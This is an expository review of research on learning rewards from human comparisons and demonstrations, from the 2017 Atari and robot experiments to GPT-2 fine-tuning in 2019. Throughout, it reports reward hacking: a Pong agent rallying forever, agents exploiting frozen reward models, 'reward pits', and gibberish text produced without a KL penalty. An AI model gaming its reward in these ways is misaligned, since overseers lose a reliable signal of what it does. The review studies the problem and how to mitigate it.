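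The most important finding was that agents did poorly if all the labels came from the start of training. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. This probably happened because an untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so labels on its play give the reward model many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. The policy then learns to return every ball and reaches long rallies, which no labeler has seen. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking and said the agent had found that hitting the ball back and forth was better than winning or losing the point.

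A labeler who saw the rallies could have corrected this by preferring clips in which the agent scores. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general needs to be intertwined with training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the labels were both collected early and based on bad play. It doesn't show what would happen with labels collected in advance on a wide range of good and bad play.

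Another ablation replaced clips with single frames. The team ran it only on the robots, since the Atari reward model needs four consecutive images to compute a reward. The agents did much worse, and the team estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Comparing two frames gives the reward model information about only two moments, rather than the dozens in two clips. The labeler can't have been confused by the single frames, because it was a program that knew the exact reward of each one. People would have the further problem that a still picture doesn't show how fast a robot is moving.

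Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Frames took almost no effort to produce, so the choice of clip length depended on the labeler's time.

The team also tested whether comparisons were better than scores. For the scores, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward by minimizing the squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores contained strictly more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot. If a clip is worth 100 and the model predicts 90, the squared error is 100. If a clip is worth 1 and the model predicts −1, the squared error is only 4, although the model has mistaken good behaviour for bad. Training therefore concentrates on the first mistake. A comparison records only which clip is better, so large rewards don't dominate as much.

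On Atari, the program limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which kept little more than its sign and removed the problem of scale. Comparisons and scores gave noticeably different results from game to game, but neither was better overall. The test favored scores, because the program gave them more consistently than people would have.

The remaining ablations are less informative. Random pairs sometimes worked better than pairs chosen by disagreement. Training a single reward model also meant choosing pairs at random, since disagreement can only be measured between models. The fair comparison for that version is with three models and random pairs, not with the full method. The team plotted the results for the single model, and for training without the penalty on large weights, but did not discuss them. They did not test the allowance for careless answers, and synthetic labels could not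 have shown its value because the program that produced them made no careless mistakes.

### What one run and a page of instructions can show

Every result with human labels comes from a single run per task, while the results with synthetic labels or the true reward are averages over five runs on the robots and three on Atari. If a human-label agent did better or worse than the average, one run cannot show whether the difference was due to the labels or to chance. This applies to the failure in Qbert, the success on Ant, and the estimate that human labels worked about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. On Hopper, progress in the single human-label run was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule.

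Because time was short, one author made the comparisons for Reacher and Half-Cheetah. Contractors made them for the other six robot tasks and knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, so those results are better evidence that non-experts can train an agent.

But these contractors were given written rules that nearly spelled out the reward. For Hopper, the instructions identified the joint that counted as the robot's centre and stated that "moving to the left is worse than not moving at all". The rules for Reacher were more exact. Contractors were to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance from the target throughout the clip to one that was near it for half the clip and far from it for the other half. An arm that is always at distance 1 has the same average distance as one that is at distance 0 for half the time and at distance 2 for the rest, so preferring the first amounts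 to a penalty that grows faster than the distance, such as its square. The instructions for the double pendulum contained a similar rule.

Someone had therefore already defined good behaviour in enough detail to write most of the formula, and the contractors applied that definition to video. This is a reasonable way to test the method, because the human labels can be compared with the true reward. It is a weaker test of whether people can convey a goal they can recognise but can't describe. The Atari instructions were looser, with one line per game and five minutes of play beforehand. Human labels had both their clearest failure and their most convincing success in the Atari games.

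### Attempts to repeat the results

Later in 2017, OpenAI made the method easier for others to try by releasing RL-Teacher, which it described in *Gathering Human Feedback*. The release contained a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people could compare clips. Excluding the agents, the code was less than 1,000 lines long.

Besides the agents for Pong and Enduro, Rahtz used synthetic labels to train one to move a dot to the middle of a square. The Enduro run began with 500 human comparisons of random play, which took about an hour. The reward model then trained for half an hour, and the policy trained for an hour while Rahtz continued labeling. The comparisons covered nearly every position the car could have on the track, so Rahtz wondered whether the reward model had learned anything general or had mostly memorized examples.

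The reproduction was much harder than the finished program suggests. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) recalled that the project was planned for three months but took eight, and cost about $850 in computing. For a couple of months the agents failed to learn because the program rescaled images and rewards incorrectly. The mistake was hard to find because the reward model still predicted the labels well. Later, correcting an error in the program's use of dropout stopped the agents from learning, again with no visible change in the reward model's accuracy. A reward model can therefore match its labeler's choices between pairs of clips and still be useless for training a policy.

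Near the end of the project, Rahtz reran the moving-dot task, the simplest of the three, with settings that had worked before. Only one of three runs succeeded. This shows how misleading a single run can be, though the original team's runs may have been more reliable because the team had more experience and better-tested code.

Neither Rahtz's version nor RL-Teacher repeated the full comparison between human and synthetic labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a more careful comparison on a two-legged walker with three goals: to stand, to walk and to run. They used the 2017 instructions for walking and wrote similar ones for the other two. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent learned from 1,000 labels, in ten rounds of 100, with a newer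 algorithm, and the team averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the agents' performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieved:

| Goal | After the first round: human | After the first round: synthetic | After the last round: human | After the last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

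Human labels were better than synthetic ones at first, when the robot's movements were mostly random and both kinds of labeler judged the same clips. Over the whole labeling period, the two differed little. After the last round, the agents trained with synthetic labels did better, and much better on standing. Metcalf and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the judgements. A person can easily tell a standing robot from a fallen one, but two robots that both stand fairly well look much the same. A program can still calculate which of them has the higher reward.

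This partly supports the 2017 finding that human labels are only slightly worse than synthetic ones, and suggests that it holds best while the agent is still bad at the task. The 2017 schedule suited that pattern because it put most of the questions early. The later study also shows that the instructions didn't distinguish walking from running, since the criteria were movement to the right and, in close cases, height. In the walking example that Metcalf and colleagues published, the robot is actually running, because both of its feet leave the ground.

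## 2018: adding demonstrations, and finding out what the reward model had learned

### Two weaknesses of comparisons

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addresses two weaknesses in the 2017 method. The first is that a labeler can judge only what the agent happens to do. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that starts with random play almost never gets that far, so its clips all look about equally bad, and comparing them teaches the reward model very little.

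The second was that comparisons carry little information. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and the team assumed about 750 comparisons an hour, so an hour of labeling yields a few hundred bits. An expert playing at 15 steps per second makes 54,000 decisions an hour, each among 18 possible actions. If these decisions were independent, they would carry about 225,000 bits. The real figure is much lower because players mostly continue what they were doing, but it is probably still far more than an hour of comparisons provides.

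An agent that only imitates can't do much better than its teacher, so the team used demonstrations to get the agent to the interesting parts of a game and comparisons to improve its play from there.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, or roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. The recordings came from earlier work on DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), which was also the algorithm that the team used to train the policy. DQfD trains a network to estimate $Q(o,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $o$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

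$$J(Q) = J_{\text{RL}}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q).$$

The first term makes the estimates consistent with the predicted rewards that follow. The second applies only to the demonstrations and pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The third penalizes large weights.

The full procedure had five steps:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone.
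2. The policy plays the game, and a labeler compares 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. As an option, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations, and records the demonstration as the better one.
4. The reward model trains on these labels. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
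5. The policy plays 100,000 steps, the labeler compares some new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The policy trains on the demonstrations twice because the first term of the sum needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and in step 1 the reward model is still untrained and produces only small random numbers.

DQfD also learns from stored experience, which Christiano and colleagues had avoided because stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Instead of storing rewards, Ibarz's team computed them with the current reward model each time the program drew a batch of old experience. The team also simplified the 2017 method by using one reward model instead of three, picking clips at random, and keeping every label rather than only the latest 3,000.

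### Results on nine games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the method on six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out SpaceInvaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games that are hard to explore and in which agents rarely do well without demonstrations. Each agent trained for 50 million steps. The full schedule provided 6,800 labels, about nine hours of human work, and the reduced schedules provided 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels were synthetic, and they ran each experiment with synthetic labels three times. People supplied the labels in single runs on the two larger schedules.

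The combined method beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so on every schedule. (The abstract's figure is seven games, which matches the number given elsewhere for about 1,000 comparisons.) In Private Eye, training on comparisons badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation, unless the team added the automatic labels.

The table shows average scores with synthetic labels on the full schedule. The agents in the fourth column also had the automatic labels.

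| Game | The expert's own average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
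| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was difficult. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, regardless of the number of labels. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label schedule did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, clearly improved performance, and half worked about as well as all of them. The team estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

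In other games the demonstrations helped little or did harm. The Enduro expert played worse than the agents, so imitating the expert held them back. In Breakout, good players knock a hole through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. The expert never did this, and automatically labeling the expert's play as better lowered the scores.

Ibarz and colleagues called the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that they beat this one expert, who lost to the computer opponent at Pong by an average of eight points. In six of the nine games, including all three hard exploration games, the agents fell well short of the expert.

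They also mostly fell short of agents trained with DQfD on the true reward, by a factor of nearly four in Breakout and 25 in Seaquest, though they did better in Pong and Private Eye. "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" points out that this comparison is unequal. An agent trained on the true reward receives it at every step, while 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

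In the 2017 Enduro experiment, an agent learned the game only when humans provided the labels. In the 2018 "comparisons only" experiment, the new algorithm scored 1,600 with synthetic labels alone, compared with about zero in 2017. The 2017 agent therefore failed with synthetic labels partly because its algorithm explored poorly, and human judgement was one of at least two ways around that problem. In BeamRider, however, the 2017 algorithm did better, scoring 10,000 points against 3,000.

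### Comparing the learned reward with the game's score

An agent trained with synthetic labels can do badly because the reward model has learned the wrong thing, or because the policy has failed to earn the reward that the model predicts. To distinguish these causes, Ibarz and colleagues took the policy and reward model from a successful run of each game and plotted predicted reward against true reward, over stretches of 25 and of 1,000 steps. If the two rewards agree, apart from scale and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the points fell reasonably close to a straight line in most games, especially over the longer stretches.

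Seaquest shows one way comparisons can lose information. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and both comparisons get the same label. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if it is also trained on pairs that connect the values in between. In Seaquest it failed to learn how much more the player scores by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. The agent never learned to come up for air. As in 2017, the end of a game carried only a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting outweighed it.

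More surprisingly, the agent played Enduro well even though the reward model fit its labels worse there than in any other game, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the labeling program often chose one of two nearly identical clips because it was a single point better. The model failed to predict these choices but did learn to score crashes low. Rahtz had found the reverse, that a reward model can match its labels and still be useless for training.

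### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In the paper's most influential experiment, the team took the reward model from the best full-schedule run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier by giving sensible rewards from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

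In the original runs, the agents had sometimes found such loopholes too. Their scores dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, and then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues attributed the recovery to the continuing supply of labels. Once an agent exploits a loophole often, the behaviour appears in the clips, the labeler marks it as bad, and the reward model learns to predict less reward for it. They found lasting reward hacking only when the labels had stopped, and concluded that human feedback throughout training is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

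This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the 2017 Pong agent, which learned from early labels to rally forever. But the labels in this experiment almost certainly came from the program that reads the game score, since there was no choice of best run among those labelled by people. A person might not recognize every behaviour that fails to score, as the program does, so the experiment supports a narrower claim.

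The new agents differed from the originals in more than their supply of labels, because each had to learn the game from the beginning under a reward model that had developed alongside another agent. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team could have trained a second set of new agents on the same reward models while continuing to collect comparisons, but they did not report such a test. A frozen model was not always harmful, since the other six games showed no comparable collapse. The three games with a collapse were those the team had added because they are hard to explore.

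*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by some of the same authors, was more cautious. It described these experiments as preliminary and called the question of whether reward hacking can be overcome in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, followed up the test on simpler tasks. They trained reward models for Half-Cheetah with synthetic labels collected throughout training, then froze them and used them to train new agents. They also varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling, while keeping the number of labels the same. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds, it did better but the new agents did worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained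 on few examples of the intermediate stages a new agent has to pass through as it learns to run.

Collecting labels throughout training can therefore protect the current agent but still produce a reward model that can't be used to train another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm or treat it as a record of what people want, but not for someone who only needs a working policy and can discard the reward model.

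In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models removed the failures. A single model often gave too high a reward to places the original agent had rarely visited, and averaging reduced these errors. This suggests a use for the ensemble Ibarz's team had dropped, though McKinney and colleagues did not test it on Atari.

Some learned rewards are less fragile. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected reward functions with feedback, then trained new policies on them. These policies were near-optimal in three simulated environments. In the glucose monitoring environment, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the corrections had taken. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that fresh labels in each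 round reduced the exploitation of the reward model but did not eliminate it.

### Why human labels did worse

In most of the nine games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. They were better only in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues identified two causes of the worse results.

The first was mistakes by the labelers, who gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. The allowance for careless answers, unchanged since 2017, amounts to a mistake rate of 5 per cent, the bottom of that range. To measure the effect of mistakes, the team added them to synthetic labels at various rates. At the rates seen in people, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Scoring is so rare in that game that few labels carry information about it, and a handful of wrong labels can outweigh them.

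*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a systematic study, later confirmed that noisy answers make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong goal. Irrelevant features that happen to correlate with good behaviour have the same effect.

The second cause was that the labelers tried to help. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome they saw, but their choices show that they were also rewarding behaviour that they thought would lead to points:

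- In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which cost nothing in the game's score. The agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
- In the exploration games, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere. This produced what the authors called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

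For example, an agent rewarded for heading towards a door can keep turning back and approaching it again, collecting the reward each time without going through. In Enduro, the 2017 labelers had rewarded getting closer to the next car, and this worked, perhaps because a car that keeps catching up with traffic ends up passing it.

These failures limit the conclusion about continued labeling. In Pong and Breakout, people labeled throughout training, and the agents still learned to prefer easy hits to points. New labels can close a loophole only if the labeler objects to the behaviour. Here the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which differed from the game's score.

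The human results again come from one run per game and schedule, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also don't show that labels from non-experts are always worse. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected crowdsourced labels for about 30 tasks and filtered them twice to remove unreliable answers. Agents trained on stored data using these labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards.

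### Ideas that did not help

Ibarz and colleagues also listed what they had tried without success. Choosing clips by disagreement, as in 2017, was no better than choosing at random, and updating several models slowed training. Together with the mixed results of 2017, this makes it doubtful that choosing by disagreement saved any labels on Atari.

Several attempts to get more out of each label also failed. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, which both have to learn to interpret the screen, made training unstable. Starting the reward model from a network already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. A technique for learning from unlabeled images, of which the agent produces millions, improved results little and made training less stable. Asking for comparisons between two clips from the demonstrations made no difference.

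The team also tried gradually removing the imitation term during training to make the agent less dependent on the expert. Scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent needed the guidance throughout training. The guidance was also brittle. When the black patch covering the score was accidentally placed slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own view, scores in the games that relied most on demonstrations fell to zero.

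### Ranking a dozen demonstrations

The experiments so far used thousands of labels, and those that used demonstrations relied on good ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which uses a dozen bad demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ comparisons.

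Sixty-six labels are far too few for a network that works from pixels, so the program creates more. It draws a stretch of 50 to 100 observations from one demonstration and an equally long stretch from a better one, and labels the second as preferred. It repeats this 6,000 times and trains a reward model on the results with the same formula as in 2017. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor player has good moments, but on average they favor the better play. The stretch from the better demonstration never starts earlier in its game than the other stretch does, because a late stretch of a bad game may look better than an early stretch of a good one.

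The team took the demonstrations from agents at successive stages of training and hid the score. A new agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the new agent scored 221. Because each demonstration was better than the last, the reward model could learn what made play better, and the new agent could continue the improvement.

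Brown and colleagues noted that the Ibarz team's agents beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite 3,400 labels. This comparison favors T-REX, because its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse and therefore much easier to beat. The 2018 agents scored higher in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong, while T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest. The T-REX figures are also the best of three runs.

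T-REX collects all its judgements before training and then freezes the reward model. According to the 2018 argument, this should make reward hacking likely. But freezing the model did no obvious harm in most games, probably because the demonstrations ranged from very bad to moderate play. The 2017 experiment with early labels lacked that range.

But in Pong, the reward model came to reward long games without a clear winner, much like the rallies of 2017. In Hero, which requires finding a way through a maze, the agent scored zero. In Qbert, the agent learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. This happened to raise the true score, although the reward model predicted that score poorly.

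The demonstrations behind these results came from agents trained on the true score, and were ranked by that score. Brown's team also paid workers on Mechanical Turk to compare the same demonstrations, and used the majority of six answers for each pair. The resulting labels were right in only 59 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the game, but the agents still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The agent learned nothing in Enduro, which had the least accurate labels. The team also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by score. It beat the best player in three of five games and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

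### Sketching rewards for a real robot

All these agents trained in simulators, which could easily produce millions of steps of practice. A real robot can't practise faster than real time, and it wears out. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) trained a robot arm to lift a green block, stack it on a red one, or lift a cloth. It replaced comparisons with a form of feedback that yields more information per minute.

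The person moves through a video of a 20-second attempt and draws a curve of how close the robot is to finishing the task, from 0 to 1. One person can mark hundreds of frames a minute this way. Different people agreed well on which moments of an attempt were better than others but not on the height of the curve. The team therefore used the sketches mainly as a source of comparisons between frames. If $s$ is the height of the sketch and $r$ the predicted reward, then for any two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ of the same attempt with $s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2$, the reward model incurs the loss

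$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}.$$

The first term is zero only if the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. A second term trains the model to separate frames in which the task is complete from the rest.

The team kept all the experience their robot had collected, whatever the task, and the reward model scored it for the new task. The policy learned from these recordings alone, without moving the robot. Out of some 37,900 stored attempts, people sketched 894 for lifting blocks and 1,201 for stacking them, and out of 36,500 they sketched 585 for lifting the cloth. With familiar blocks, the robot succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at lifting and 60 per cent at stacking. With blocks it had never seen, it succeeded in 50 and 40 per cent. It lifted the cloth in 74 per cent of 50 attempts. Block policies trained only on recordings of the task in question almost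 always failed.

The first reward models here also had loopholes, which the team called delusions. A policy would learn some undesired behaviour that the model scored highly. A person then sketched some of these attempts, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy. Two or three such rounds were usually enough. Ibarz and colleagues had proposed the same correction, but here people supplied the feedback, in large batches, on physical tasks. The team did not measure how well the policies would have performed without it.

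In another experiment, a person corrected the reward model while the robot practised plugging a USB key into a computer. The team began with 100 sketched demonstrations and added about 65 more sketches. Within eight hours, the robot succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, averaged over three repetitions.

Besides sketching, people had steered the robot at least part of the time in about 32 hours of the recordings stored for the block tasks. Sketching requires a task with visible progress towards an end. Cabi and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to sketch a progress curve for walking, which repeats the same cycle, or for a task where the right speed varies. Christiano's contractors could judge walking robots, though, by comparing clips.

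## 2019: the method moves to language models

The robot and Atari tasks had a true reward, so researchers could check what the agents had learned from the comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to goals that have no such score, such as writing a cheerful paragraph or a good summary. All eight researchers on the paper worked at OpenAI, and three of them had also worked on the 2017 paper.

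The policy was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It had learned from web pages to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and it writes by choosing one token after another. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action.

The 2017 networks began with random weights, so labelers first had to compare aimless movements. GPT-2 could already write grammatical English, and the labelers' choices only had to steer it. Because the reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, it did not have to learn English from a few thousand labels. The team added a final layer with random weights to convert what the network computed about a prompt and a response into a single score.

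The team tried to have the policy and the reward model share one network, which might have saved computing and kept the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation, but several attempts failed. The policy trained on 2 million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model accurate took so many passes over those labels that it memorized them. Ibarz's team had also failed to make shared weights work on Atari.

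### Choosing the best of four texts

For each prompt, labelers picked the best of four responses. A prompt such as a news article takes time to read, and showing four responses instead of two gets more information from each reading. A choice among four conveys at most two bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

An earlier version had labelers rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its new texts. If most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

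If $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the responses and $y_b$ is the one the labeler picked, the reward model $r$ trains to minimize

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat P_b\big], \qquad \hat P_b = \frac{\exp r(x, y_b)}{\exp r(x, y_0) + \exp r(x, y_1) + \exp r(x, y_2) + \exp r(x, y_3)},$$

where $\hat P_b$ is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the labels. The paper leaves out the minus sign, but without it training would lower the score of the chosen text. With two responses in place of four, this is the 2017 formula, except that each text gets one score as a whole and not a sum of scores for its steps. If all four responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 25 per cent chance of winning. A response that scores 1 higher than the other three has a 48 per cent chance.

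The reward model trained on each label only once, to avoid memorizing the labels. Its scores were then rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on texts from the untuned GPT-2.

In offline collection, labelers judged only responses from the untuned model. In online collection, they also judged texts from the policy as it trained, and the program rebuilt the reward model 19 times, each time starting from a fresh copy of GPT-2 and training on all the labels collected so far. As in 2017, the program requested labels less often as training went on, with three quarters of the labels collected after the start coming in the first half of the run.

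### A penalty for moving away from GPT-2

A reward model trained on a few thousand ordinary texts can give a high score to a very strange one. To keep the policy away from such texts, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. The policy trains on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

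Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in response to $x$, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy is 100 times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value for news articles, the deduction is 0.46, nearly half a standard deviation of the reward. The average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, in nats, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

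The penalty serves three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, because a policy that always writes the same few texts gives them far higher probabilities than the original model did. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. In the style tasks, it is also part of the goal, because the labelers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

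The team also trained a policy without the penalty to write text that a computer program would classify as positive. Whatever the prompt, the policy wrote strings of words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus, which encourages variety, also led to gibberish.

With the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

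$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy makes the higher-scoring texts more likely among those the original model might have written. If one text scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of one standard deviation raises the odds by a factor of about 22,000, so the penalty still leaves the policy a lot of room to change.

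Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended with quite different divergences from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. In the style tasks, the program therefore adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2 per cent at a time to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text.

The policy was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which reuses each batch of outputs for several updates but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study by the open-source machine learning company Hugging Face, reports that this fraction was 20 per cent in the original code. The code applies the KL penalty at every token, while the reward model's score comes only at the end of the text. PPO therefore has direct information about which words moved the policy away from GPT-2, but has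 to infer from a single score which words the labelers would have liked.

### Two writing styles from 5,000 labels

In the first two tasks, GPT-2 continued passages from novels for up to 24 tokens. The labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. They worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies labels, and learned the task from brief instructions and about 50 examples that the researchers had labeled.

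Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 labels collected offline to the untuned model 88 per cent of the time for cheerful text and 86 per cent for descriptive text. These figures come from majority votes of three labelers on 1,024 passages per task. More labels made no clear difference. The same policy won 48 per cent of comparisons with one trained on 20,000 labels for cheerful text and 47 per cent for descriptive text. Against a policy trained on 5,000 labels collected online, it won 50 and 48 per cent respectively.

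In 77 per cent of cases, the labelers also preferred the cheerful policy to one trained on a classifier of Amazon product reviews. The classifier-trained policy could write as if it were reviewing something. One of its continuations of a tense scene between two characters, Ailia and Gunnar, was "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The policy trained on human choices wrote that Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back.

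The paper prints nine randomly sampled continuations from this policy, and seven of them mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from the untuned model. The sample is small, but it suggests that the policy had learned to mention smiles as a reliable way to make a passage look happy.

The researchers also tested the method with a simulated labeler, as in 2017, using the review classifier as the true reward. The resulting policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. That is four to twelve times as many labels as the method had needed from people, although the simulated labeler made no mistakes.

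Both findings can be true, because the tests measured different things. The human test measured whether people preferred the new text to the old. The untuned model wasn't trained to favor happy text, so a policy that can roughly recognize it can win easily. GPT-2 could probably do this before it saw any labels, since earlier work had shown that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. The simulated test measured how close the policy came to the score of direct training, on a scale exact enough to register small gains. The human tasks had no such upper limit for comparison, so a policy trained on 5,000 labels may have been well short of the best possible.

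Labelers may also have missed further gains. In the cheerful task, two labelers picked the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, so a slightly better policy would have won few extra comparisons. The simulated test also used a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and an odd goal, since a classifier trained on product reviews was scoring fiction. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences mattered. The team also did not repeat the runs that used human labels, so chance may have hidden a modest gain from the extra labels.

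### Summaries that mostly copied

Summarization needed far more labels. The main policies learned from 60,000, collected during training. GPT-2 summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The prompt was the article or post followed by the same marker, and the policy wrote up to 75 tokens. The main policies did not use the human-written summaries.

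The table shows how often the labelers preferred these policies to various alternatives, again over 1,024 texts with three labelers each.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
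| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| 60,000 labels collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 labels collected online | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 labels collected online | 79% | 47% |

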